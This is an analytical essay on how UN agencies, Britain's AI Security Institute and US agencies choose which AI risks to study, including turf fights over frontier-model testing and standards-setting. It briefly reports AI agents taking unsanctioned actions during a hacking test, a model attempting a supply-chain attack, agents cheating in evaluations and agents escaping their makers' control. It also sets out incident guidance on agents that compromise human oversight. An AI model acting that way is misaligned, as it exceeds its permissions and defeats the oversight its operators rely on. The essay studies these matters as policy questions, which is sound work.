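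Where governments did discuss safety, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The authors found little on what they call structural safety, which includes advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and the weakening of democratic oversight. This category is broader than loss of control, and the study doesn't measure how often governments mentioned loss of control by itself. Kenya did raise structural concerns in its strategy, listing the power of platforms and "data colonialism" as problems.

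The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. Iluobe and Selvan reported no check on whether a second reader would have given the same scores. They rated Ethiopia's strategy medium to high on safety, yet in the text they grouped Ethiopia with countries that focus much more on adoption. They collected only statements in which AI was a central focus and left out some material because of language. The emphasis on development is so uniform that these problems probably don't change that finding, but the finer comparisons between countries are less reliable.

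The study supports the objection on the main point. Many of the governments that UN agencies serve do want AI for development, so an agency that emphasises access and skills is giving them what they ask for. The authors also suggest a reason for the neglect of structural risks that is unrelated to UN officials. Disinformation and bias fit existing regulations, and they produce identifiable victims and political pressure. Governments, too, may therefore prefer the risks they know how to handle, and agencies may adopt that preference from them.

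But the agencies also have some influence on what their members want. UNESCO designed its readiness assessment to help countries shape their AI strategies, and planned to start with 50 countries from every region. UNDP had its own version and hoped to extend it to 35 countries in 2024. A government that writes its strategy with UNESCO's help may well stress ethics, and UNESCO could later cite that strategy as proof of demand. To find out whether the demand existed before UNESCO's help, a researcher would have to compare what governments said before and after an assessment.

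The objection also does not easily explain why the agencies describe AI differently. The ITU, UNESCO and the ILO have nearly the same member states, so their descriptions should be much the same if they simply reflected what governments wanted. Their founding competences explain the differences better. Members' wishes may explain the agencies' shared focus on development and near-term harms. The two explanations overlap, however, because governments tend to send telecommunications officials to the ITU and labour officials to the ILO, where employers and unions also have votes. Part of the framing may therefore happen inside national governments, when a ministry decides what to say at its own agency.

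Powerful members can also restrict how an agency describes AI. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the United States wanted the ITU's resolution on AI to replace that term with "super intelligence" and to drop its mentions of shared concerns. It also proposed barring the ITU from helping to govern or regulate AI and from working on AI ethics. Two years earlier, American diplomats had told other governments to rely on agencies such as the ITU instead of creating new ones. The US position changed with a new administration, although the ITU's competence had not changed.

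The 2026 conference settled on priorities that fit a telecommunications agency. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the final texts. The AI priorities it lists are standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise for developing countries. These suit the ITU's staff and many of its poorer members, and they avoid the subjects that the United States wanted to rule out. The ITU has restricted the provisional texts to authorised users, so outsiders cannot yet check how much of the American proposal survived.

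## Declining a risk: the British institute drops bias and keeps loss of control

Agencies seldom leave a record of avoiding a problem, but there is one for Britain's AI Security Institute. The previous government founded it to study bias, among other things. Fifteen months later, in February 2025, the minister in charge of it wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias. The scope that ministers gave the institute can therefore be compared with the work it did before and after they changed that scope.

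### The institute's scope in 2023 and 2025

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in October 2023 and said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). A week later the government listed four priorities for the institute's early evaluations: capabilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation. The institute was to build on others' work on these effects, including that of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body.

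In his letter of 24 February 2025, Kyle told the committee's chair that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was addressing those matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely. In his written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he used softer language and described an existing practice rather than a decision. He said the institute's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects and that its new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

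Kyle excluded freedom of speech, which is odd because it was not among the four founding priorities. The nearest items were disinformation campaigns and effects on democracy. He may have been reassuring people who feared the institute would police speech, rather than closing a programme.

Kyle kept loss of control on the institute's agenda. In both documents he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Ten days earlier, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he had said more bluntly that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Some early coverage missed this. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) reported that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok.

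In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published its own interpretation of its remit, *Our Research Agenda*. The table compares the founding priorities, Kyle's letter and this agenda.

| Risk | November 2023 | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime only | Included | Included |
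| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Disruption of the labour market | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Included |

### Competing explanations

Kyle, the minister, may simply have made the choice himself. He announced the renaming as his own act and set up a criminal misuse team inside the institute at the same time. Meyer thought Kyle was bringing British policy into line with Donald Trump's. In the same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration on inclusive AI. A wish to please Washington would explain why Kyle dropped bias and mentioned freedom of speech, but not why he kept loss of control, since the American vice president had just told the summit that he had not come to talk about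 AI safety.

Kyle himself attributed the change to a division of labour, which works only as well as other officials' arrangements for dealing with bias.

A less flattering possibility is that the institute secured its future by moving closer to the security services. It had reason to seek protection, because it had no legal powers and any minister could cut it. In November 2024 its leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to give it a basis in law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still could not compel companies to share their models.

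Testing models for bias is also the sort of task Wilson thought executives would refuse, because it brings critics. An institute that did it would have to choose a definition of fairness, and any choice would anger somebody. Kyle came close to saying this in Munich. He said the institute's staff were scientists and so were not deciding what counted as bias: "They are not politicians – nor should they be."

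Finally, perhaps nothing changed, as Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, maintained. A government spokesperson quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* went further, saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". This is wrong about the plan for bias, because the founding paper listed biased outputs under the heading "Evaluation priorities", but it could still be a fair description of the work the institute did.

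Critics objected to the change regardless of the motive. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that it might leave a range of harms unaddressed, and that he could not tell whether the government still had a plan for them (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. His objection would be much weaker if another body had clearly taken over the work.

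Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that transparency and security support each other, and that a government which ignores the data used to train AI models leaves decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms. The institute later studied training data for security reasons, examining how attackers could poison it and whether developers could make biological models safer by filtering it. That work does not address Dudfield's complaint about transparency.

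### What the institute published and funded

The AI Security Institute published 72 blog posts between its renaming and 26 October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, 45 were about a particular type of risk: 19 (42 per cent) about misuse, 18 (40 per cent) about loss of control and 8 (18 per cent) about effects on society. The other 27 were about testing methods, partnerships and the organisation itself. None of the 72 posts was about bias.

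These shares are rough because a short note on a new partnership counts as much as months of research, and some posts, such as one on whether AI agents can break out of closed test environments, could fit either of two groups. The count also probably understates misuse, because the institute does not publish all its work on dangerous science. Figures for staff or spending on each risk would be better evidence.

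The list also includes 25 posts from the year before the renaming, starting in February 2024. None mentions bias in its title or summary, and only two concern effects on society. In May 2024 the institute described tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the abilities of AI agents and the strength of safeguards. Ilott and Leung did list "impacts on society" among its tests that November, and Meyer found that it had invited grant applications on how AI might reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services. Still, the published work supports Hogarth better than the founding paper does. Bias was in the institute's plan but hardly appeared in its work, much as OSHA's mandate covered health hazards while its inspectors wrote up safety violations.

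The institute continued to study other effects of AI on society. It has studied whether chatbots mislead voters, how AI persuades people, and how much it raises productivity at work. Its 2025 agenda introduced a programme on "societal resilience", which covers overreliance on AI, unreliable outputs and changes in the labour market. The institute would have had little reason to start this programme if it were limiting itself to national security.

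The institute's grants favoured loss of control. By February 2026 it led a £27 million fund, partly financed by partners, that supported 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It had also made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research on AI's wider effects on society.

The AI Security Institute continued to expand its work on loss of control in 2026. In a job advertisement that closed in March, it said it was building a new team because models of this risk were far less developed than those for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May it published a report on what could make AI systems harder to oversee. In December it reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most advanced AI systems were becoming harder to oversee.

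Some of the institute's later work responded to an incident in 2026, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability. The institute disclosed the incident, then investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. It also tested whether an OpenAI model would do the same in simulations. But the institute was already interested in loss of control. In spring 2025 it had published tests of whether AI systems could copy themselves and of measures for controlling AI agents. The incident also shows that an agency that only does research can still be blamed for a loss of control, because the testing itself can go wrong.

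### Who took up bias

Kyle gave no budget or staff numbers for the bias work in either his letter or his statement. The closest available figure is an £11 million government fund for new assurance technology, mentioned by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, which is a sixth of the institute's annual budget. It is unclear how much of the fund is for detecting discrimination. The government spokesperson who defended the renaming also said that ministers would support regulators in keeping up with AI, but gave no figures.

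The department that Kyle said was addressing bias no longer exists. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided up its functions. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the institute itself went to the Cabinet Office, while online safety and misinformation went to the culture department. The government's equality office moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government ministry. The announcement did not specify who would be responsible for bias in AI, and at least three departments could now assume that another was responsible.

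The public record only partly supports the division of labour that Kyle described. The programmes he named are real, but the record does not show that anyone took over the institute's share of the work with comparable funding and staff. This doesn't prove that bias is neglected, since regulators can act against discrimination without a dedicated AI budget.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff, its main asset, which is an argument for keeping its remit narrow. But they also think that no public body is better placed to help build a British assurance industry, and that ministers would have to widen its mandate to do this. If they are right, assurance did not obviously belong with another body. However, they have in mind firms that test models for many purposes, not bias in particular.

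### Closer to the security services

The institute has grown closer to the security services. Its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, and the institute also works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. By December 2025 its director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In October 2026 the institute and the cyber centre joined other bodies in issuing the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

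These ties are weak evidence that the institute was seeking turf, because some of them are older than the renaming. At its launch, the institute already had an advisory board that included people from national security. Kyle included the newer partnerships in his announcement, and no public document shows that the institute asked for them. If the government released the institute's advice to ministers from the months before February 2025, that would settle who proposed the change.

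The clearest sign of institutional interest is how the institute describes loss of control. In *Our priority research areas*, its call for alignment projects, the AI Security Institute asks how to stop AI systems from acting in ways that "pose risks to our collective security". Researchers had worked on alignment for years without calling it a security problem. By describing it as one, the institute could keep this work under its new name, and nobody made a similar case for bias. But Kyle described loss of control the same way, so the institute may have been following him, or he may have been using language its staff had given him.

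The evidence suggests that the institute was already neglecting bias before the minister made this official policy. His decision explains the new name and the work on crime, but not why an institute with a mandate to study bias had published so little about it in the preceding year.

The move to the Cabinet Office may eventually help distinguish between these explanations. The institute no longer answers to the technology secretary, and its new principal could restore bias to its remit. None of its posts in the three months after the move concerned bias, but that is too short a time to show much.

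### Staff expertise as a cause

The institute may have neglected bias because its staff's expertise lay elsewhere. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months assembling people who could test the most advanced models. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 researchers. The AI Security Institute says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its technical staff come from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories, but it doesn't say how many come from each or how many had worked on discrimination.

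Researchers with that background may have read very little about bias. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They took the ethics papers from two conferences and the safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Words for racial disparity, injustice and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and words for catastrophic risks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) almost only in the safety papers.

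Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a language model to rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. About 95 per cent of the papers scored low on both measures. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics.

The choice of papers accounts for some of this divide, since one of the two ethics conferences is devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency. The ratings are also less certain than the percentages suggest. The researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. The study also found common ground between the two fields, for example on explaining how models reach their answers and on weaknesses in AI governance. It has no direct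 evidence about the institute's staff, but it makes it plausible that people hired from AI safety research would see bias as somebody else's subject even if they weren't thinking about turf.

Staff expertise explains the institute's early agenda better than its later one. The founding paper made bias one of the institute's subjects before most of the staff had been hired, so managers could have recruited people who knew about discrimination. They did recruit for other new subjects, including crime in 2025 and further work on loss of control in 2026. They also employed social scientists, who ran large experiments on persuasion and on what chatbots tell voters. Those scientists could probably have tested a chatbot for bias, so the institute was more likely unwilling to do this work than unable.

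### Singapore and the international network

For its early work with the British institute, Singapore chose a different kind of body in November 2023, an existing telecommunications and media regulator called the Infocomm Media Development Authority. Its minister, Josephine Teo, said the aim was to build tools for evaluating advanced models, as in Britain. But a year later the authority also ran an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. The exercise shows that a government can test a model's answers for bias, as it can for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, though discrimination in practice is harder to test for. One exercise does not show that Singapore ranks the risks differently from Britain.

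In November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents of the British institute in other countries or regions, shortly before the institutes first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work but doesn't specify which risks it addresses. That suits both institutes whose main skill is testing and governments that disagree about AI safety, including the American one, which had already removed "safety" from its own centre's name.

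## Fights over jurisdiction: who tests advanced models in the United States

Britain has one main body for testing advanced AI models, so the argument there was about which risks it should study. In the United States, officials have also fought over which agency should do the testing. A jurisdictional fight is a dispute between agencies that want to control the same task. Turf-seeking does not always lead to such fights, because an agency can also expand by taking on work that no other agency wants.

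Which agency wins the right to test advanced models can determine which risk the government measures. Suppose a president asks for a test of whether a new model is dangerous. An intelligence agency that specialises in computer networks would probably test whether the model can break into them, because its staff know how to design that test and judge the results. A weapons laboratory might test whether the model helps someone make nerve gas. Each could honestly report that it had tested the model for danger, and the president might not realise that the choice of agency had decided which risk was tested.

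Turf-seeking shapes the agenda only if the agency is chosen before the risks are. A president who gives the job to the government's best hackers because he already worries about hacking is delegating sensibly. The American case helps separate the two because the government already had a testing centre with a longer list of risks before the fight began.

### CAISI before the fight

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and the Trump administration at first considered keeping "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom had seen a draft press release that left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Five days later, on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

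Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025), but he kept security testing among CAISI's main tasks. The centre would lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities and focus on demonstrable risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI with foreign AI and help companies develop voluntary standards.

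On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it had renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not name any risks but refers to Lutnick's directives, so the stated focus was still on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

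CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. Experts from other agencies could take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, although Lutnick had told CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations. Classified testing may have brought a small civilian centre closer to work that the intelligence agencies considered theirs, or CAISI may have been accommodating those agencies' own testers.

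### The dispute after Mythos

When this announcement came, Washington was already arguing about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Mythos had found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, says in its guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos.

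The Next Web describes a fight among three groups. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a small White House unit, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that if intelligence agencies ran the tests, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would regard the tests as a weapon. A group of pro-industry aides thought that any regulation would make American companies lose their lead.

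These arguments come mostly from unnamed people, and The Next Web was partly repeating other outlets' reporting. The public events are consistent with a serious dispute. NIST removed the May announcement from its website within days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI was instructed to take it down, while the White House was working on an executive order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*). On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an order at the last minute, saying it might weaken America's advantage.

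CAISI was in a weak position for such a fight. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and NIST's director has since run CAISI as well.

On 2 June Trump signed a different order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its text is the strongest evidence of who won. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks; and CISA, which defends civilian government networks.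 The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to show those models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

The three agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, but the secretary had no decision to make. Trump did not mention CAISI. He ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for AI models.

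The Treasury gained the most jurisdiction. Horizon observes that the department had very limited involvement in AI policy six months earlier, and Trump now also put it in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Bessent took on these tasks, which are well outside his department's traditional work, while continuing to accuse the IMF and the World Bank of mission creep. Trump attached no new money to the tasks, so a department would have had little reason to seek them if it wanted only a bigger budget, but plenty if it wanted influence over a subject important to banks.

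### What happened to CAISI afterwards

In June, news outlets reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The instruction is not public, and the best written evidence of it is a letter from Ted Budd, a Republican senator, to two White House officials on 26 June. In it, Senator Budd's office (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June and asks the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Transformer also reported that the administration had blocked publication of the centre's model assessments.

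The halt was not complete. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. The centre has also since published guidance on methods and incidents. More accurately, outsiders stopped seeing most of its findings about American models. They had no right to see them even before June, because the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic never provided for publication.

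The centre took its present name in the autumn. NIST last edited its main AI page, now titled "Super intelligence", on 30 September, and news reports were calling the centre CAISSI by 12 October. The centre's published remit is almost word for word the one Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so we can't infer from the new name which risks it studies.

Reports about who directs the centre rest on unnamed sources. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had himself invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination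 problems with Commerce.

Each official had a reason to prefer their own version. Commerce could present a loss as its own idea, and the White House could present a takeover as good management. If the invitation was real, it dates from around April, when Mythos appeared. A department defending its turf would not normally invite rivals in unless it feared losing the centre completely.

In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that staff were answering informally to a White House office. This matches the October account, though both may have the same sources. The story, which ABC News republished, also described critics' fears that the centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring it more prominence and money.

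### Why the new process covers only cyber

The table compares the risks in CAISI's remit, the May agreements and the June order.

| Risk | CAISI's remit, June 2025 | Testing agreements, May 2026 | Executive order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Included through the remit | The only capability that agencies must assess |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Included through the remit | Not mentioned |
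| Loss of control | Only hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Near-term harms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only fraud and hacking, as crimes to prosecute |

Trump's order did not cancel CAISI's remit, so the centre may still test models for biological and chemical risks. The order added a second testing process, run by more senior agencies with access to secret information, and limited it to cyber risks. That limit makes the order look much narrower than the earlier texts, but the government may be testing for as many risks as before.

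If the winning agencies' expertise led the order to focus on hacking, it most likely did so through the drafting. According to Horizon, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting, and the order requires other agencies to consult the office at nearly every step. Cyber security officials thus helped write an order that defines an advanced model by its cyber capability. Trump chose the lead agencies and the subject of the tests in the same section of the order, so the NSA did not win a general testing job and then narrow it to hacking.

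According to The Next Web, the cancelled May order would have set up pre-release safety evaluations and given CAISI a formal mandate. Mythos had appeared before either text, so it alone cannot explain why only the May order included CAISI. But The Next Web does not report whether the May draft covered biological weapons. The draft may have been just as focused on cyber, with a different agency in charge.

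Horizon offers a simpler explanation, that the current agencies lead because AI is transforming cyber security in particular. On this view, a similar shock in biology would bring in the agencies that deal with biological incidents. The Treasury's role supports this, because a finance ministry probably would not have helped to lead AI testing without a model that threatened banks.

Mythos explains why cyber risks got attention better than it explains why other risks did not. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have classified facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Kratsios had suggested in 2025 that the department could evaluate AI's risks in those fields. Trump gave it no task in the June order, though he gave it several in a memorandum on national security three days later. Perhaps his officials thought existing arrangements for biology were good enough.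 That division of labour would be reasonable if CAISI had the money and authority to do its part.

The President's advisers had less obvious influence on which risk the test covers. Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, reportedly pushed for a voluntary scheme, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version. These interventions help to explain why companies can decline to take part, but not why the test is about hacking, except that a narrow test suits anyone who wants little regulation.

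Mythos is probably the main reason the government created a cyber test, and turf may help explain why it created nothing comparable for other risks. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker, because that claim depends on who drafted the order, which no public document shows.

### Where loss of control fits

Federal policy recognised loss of control as a risk before this fight. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden listed a model's ability to evade human control among the dangers of advanced AI. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. When Lutnick set CAISI's remit, he mentioned covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, so the remit did not expressly cover an American model that deceived its own developers.

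CAISI could still study such behaviour, because the risks Lutnick listed were only examples, but it had no explicit instruction to work on loss of control. It did have people who understood the subject, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and was, according to Transformer, CAISI's head of AI safety. The centre also published a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

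The June order did not change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. In the memorandum three days later, Trump required national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable", but this requirement does not apply to the models that companies release to everyone else.

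Loss of control came closer to having an official place in the federal government in October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits or human oversight. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

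The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. These include giving agents only the access they need, monitoring their network connections, rehearsing for incidents, building ways to stop an agent quickly, and telling the government when something goes wrong. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) uses a plainer term for the problem than the guidance does, "rogue AI agents."

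The agencies based these practices on existing rules for cyber security, especially NIST's own. In a footnote, they acknowledged that a control incident need not involve cyber security, since an agent might move physical machinery or make unauthorised payments. But when the NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October, the only examples it gave were forbidden network activity, the removal of sensitive data, and breaking into computer systems.

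The NSA's press release is the clearest American evidence that an agency's competence affects how it describes a risk, because the NSA was describing the same incidents as the joint text. But it is only a press release, and the NSA wrote it partly for network defenders, who would naturally want examples from their own work.

The October guidance followed a summer of reports about AI agents escaping their makers' control, and may have been a reaction to them. But some of the groundwork was older. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting on 14 May with more than 400 participants, which NIST held in response to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The participants discussed harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. This makes it less likely that the agencies took up the subject only in response to the summer's reports.

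No public document gives an American agency the job of measuring how likely a model is to escape control, or the power to stop a model that does. The agencies advise companies and ask them to report incidents. A blame-averse agency would choose this role because it allows involvement without responsibility for the outcome, although voluntary guidance was also the only kind that suited Trump's AI policy.

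### Several testers or one

Overlap between agencies is not necessarily wasteful. The NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists, CAISI has people who have trained advanced models, and the weapons laboratories have chemists and biologists. No single agency could easily hire all of them. In his letter, Budd similarly praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the agency work with CAISI. According to Horizon, the two already cooperate on evaluations.

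Using several tests can also catch dangerous abilities that a single test would miss. If each of two tests misses a dangerous ability one time in five, and they miss for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only one time in 25. This advantage disappears if the testers use the same method, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are developing a single benchmark together, so their involvement does not provide three independent checks.

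The first argument against overlap is that both agencies are short of resources. CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The think tank IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do the tasks the AI Action Plan assigns it. With overlap, a company might have to submit the same model to two underfunded agencies that ask similar questions about hacking and have no time for anything else.

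Gaps are a bigger problem than duplication. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary process could miss models if major developers declined to join, if the NSA defined "covered" narrowly, or if 30 days were too short. It also found the organisations' roles unclear. A model that is poor at hacking but good at biology would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could test it, but neither the developer nor anyone else in government has a legal duty to act on the result.

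Officials have already ignored or nearly ignored CAISI's testing once. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model involved a few days earlier, but that a struggle among Bessent, Wiles, Sacks and others decided the matter. If this is right, the agency that tests models gains less influence from that job than the fight over it suggests.

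### Secrecy and the public agenda

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed public report on a model's hacking skills would show criminals which model to use, and developers who knew the exact test could train their models to pass it. Testers may also need classified information to recognise a serious threat. The NSA routinely handles such information, which is an argument for giving it the lead.

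But secrecy affects which risks people outside government can discuss. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". If a classified test found that a model had become dangerous, most legislators, journalists and academics would not hear of it. They also could not tell whether the government had found no biological risks or had not looked for any. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepted that few people would object to the order's cyber tasks in isolation, but criticized the lack of openness around them.

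The public record has also become lopsided toward the faults of Chinese models. In late November, the only model assessment on CAISI's page concerned a Chinese system, so someone who relied on that page would learn almost nothing about the faults of American models. Companies and foreign governments partly fill the gap. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic have described flaws that the British institute found in their latest models, but none that CAISI found.

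Secrecy also makes the turf explanation harder to test. If the NSA's staff had extended their benchmark to biology or loss of control, that would count against the claim that agencies measure only what they already know, but outsiders could not find out. The same applies to measures outside the order. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with companies, and that lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc".

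### The position in December 2026

By December the NSA still made the final decision on which models the classified process covers. The proposed evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence had not become public policy, but in October Trump had made the director, Jay Clayton, his AI czar to coordinate federal work on AI. The intelligence agencies therefore have a strong position even without their own centre.

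CAISSI is still part of NIST, and its remit still includes biological and chemical risks. On 24 November it opened a consultation on how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user, as described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Researchers often measure uplift by testing whether a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. The centre's closer ties to the White House have not yet visibly changed what it works on, though a few weeks is too soon to expect that.

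Its future is also uncertain because no law sets out its tasks. A bill Congress considered in the summer would have made those tasks permanent, raised its funding to $20 million and ordered a study of whether it should leave NIST. Until a similar law passes, the President's advisers can move the work again.

In September, Trump also asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the story ABC News republished.

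## Standards: what can be agreed and measured gets written down

A company that polices itself, or that must obey a law written in general terms, needs someone to define careful behaviour, and standards bodies do much of that work. Unlike a safety institute, which employs its own scientists, a standards body relies mostly on outsiders to write its documents, and it publishes only what they can agree on. When a standard omits a risk, turf-seeking may be the cause, or the people writing the standard may have had no accepted way to describe the risk.

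### How a standard is made

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A national member, such as the British Standards Institution, usually proposes the new standard. The members of the relevant committee vote on the proposal, and several of them must promise to provide experts. Those experts write and revise drafts until there is "consensus", meaning that no important group keeps up a serious objection. The national members then vote on the text, with one vote per country. The process takes 18 to 36 months, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 people with experience of AI standards.

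According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can start work on a standard by sending CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements the standard should cover. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, then writes the drafts. National members comment and vote at a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

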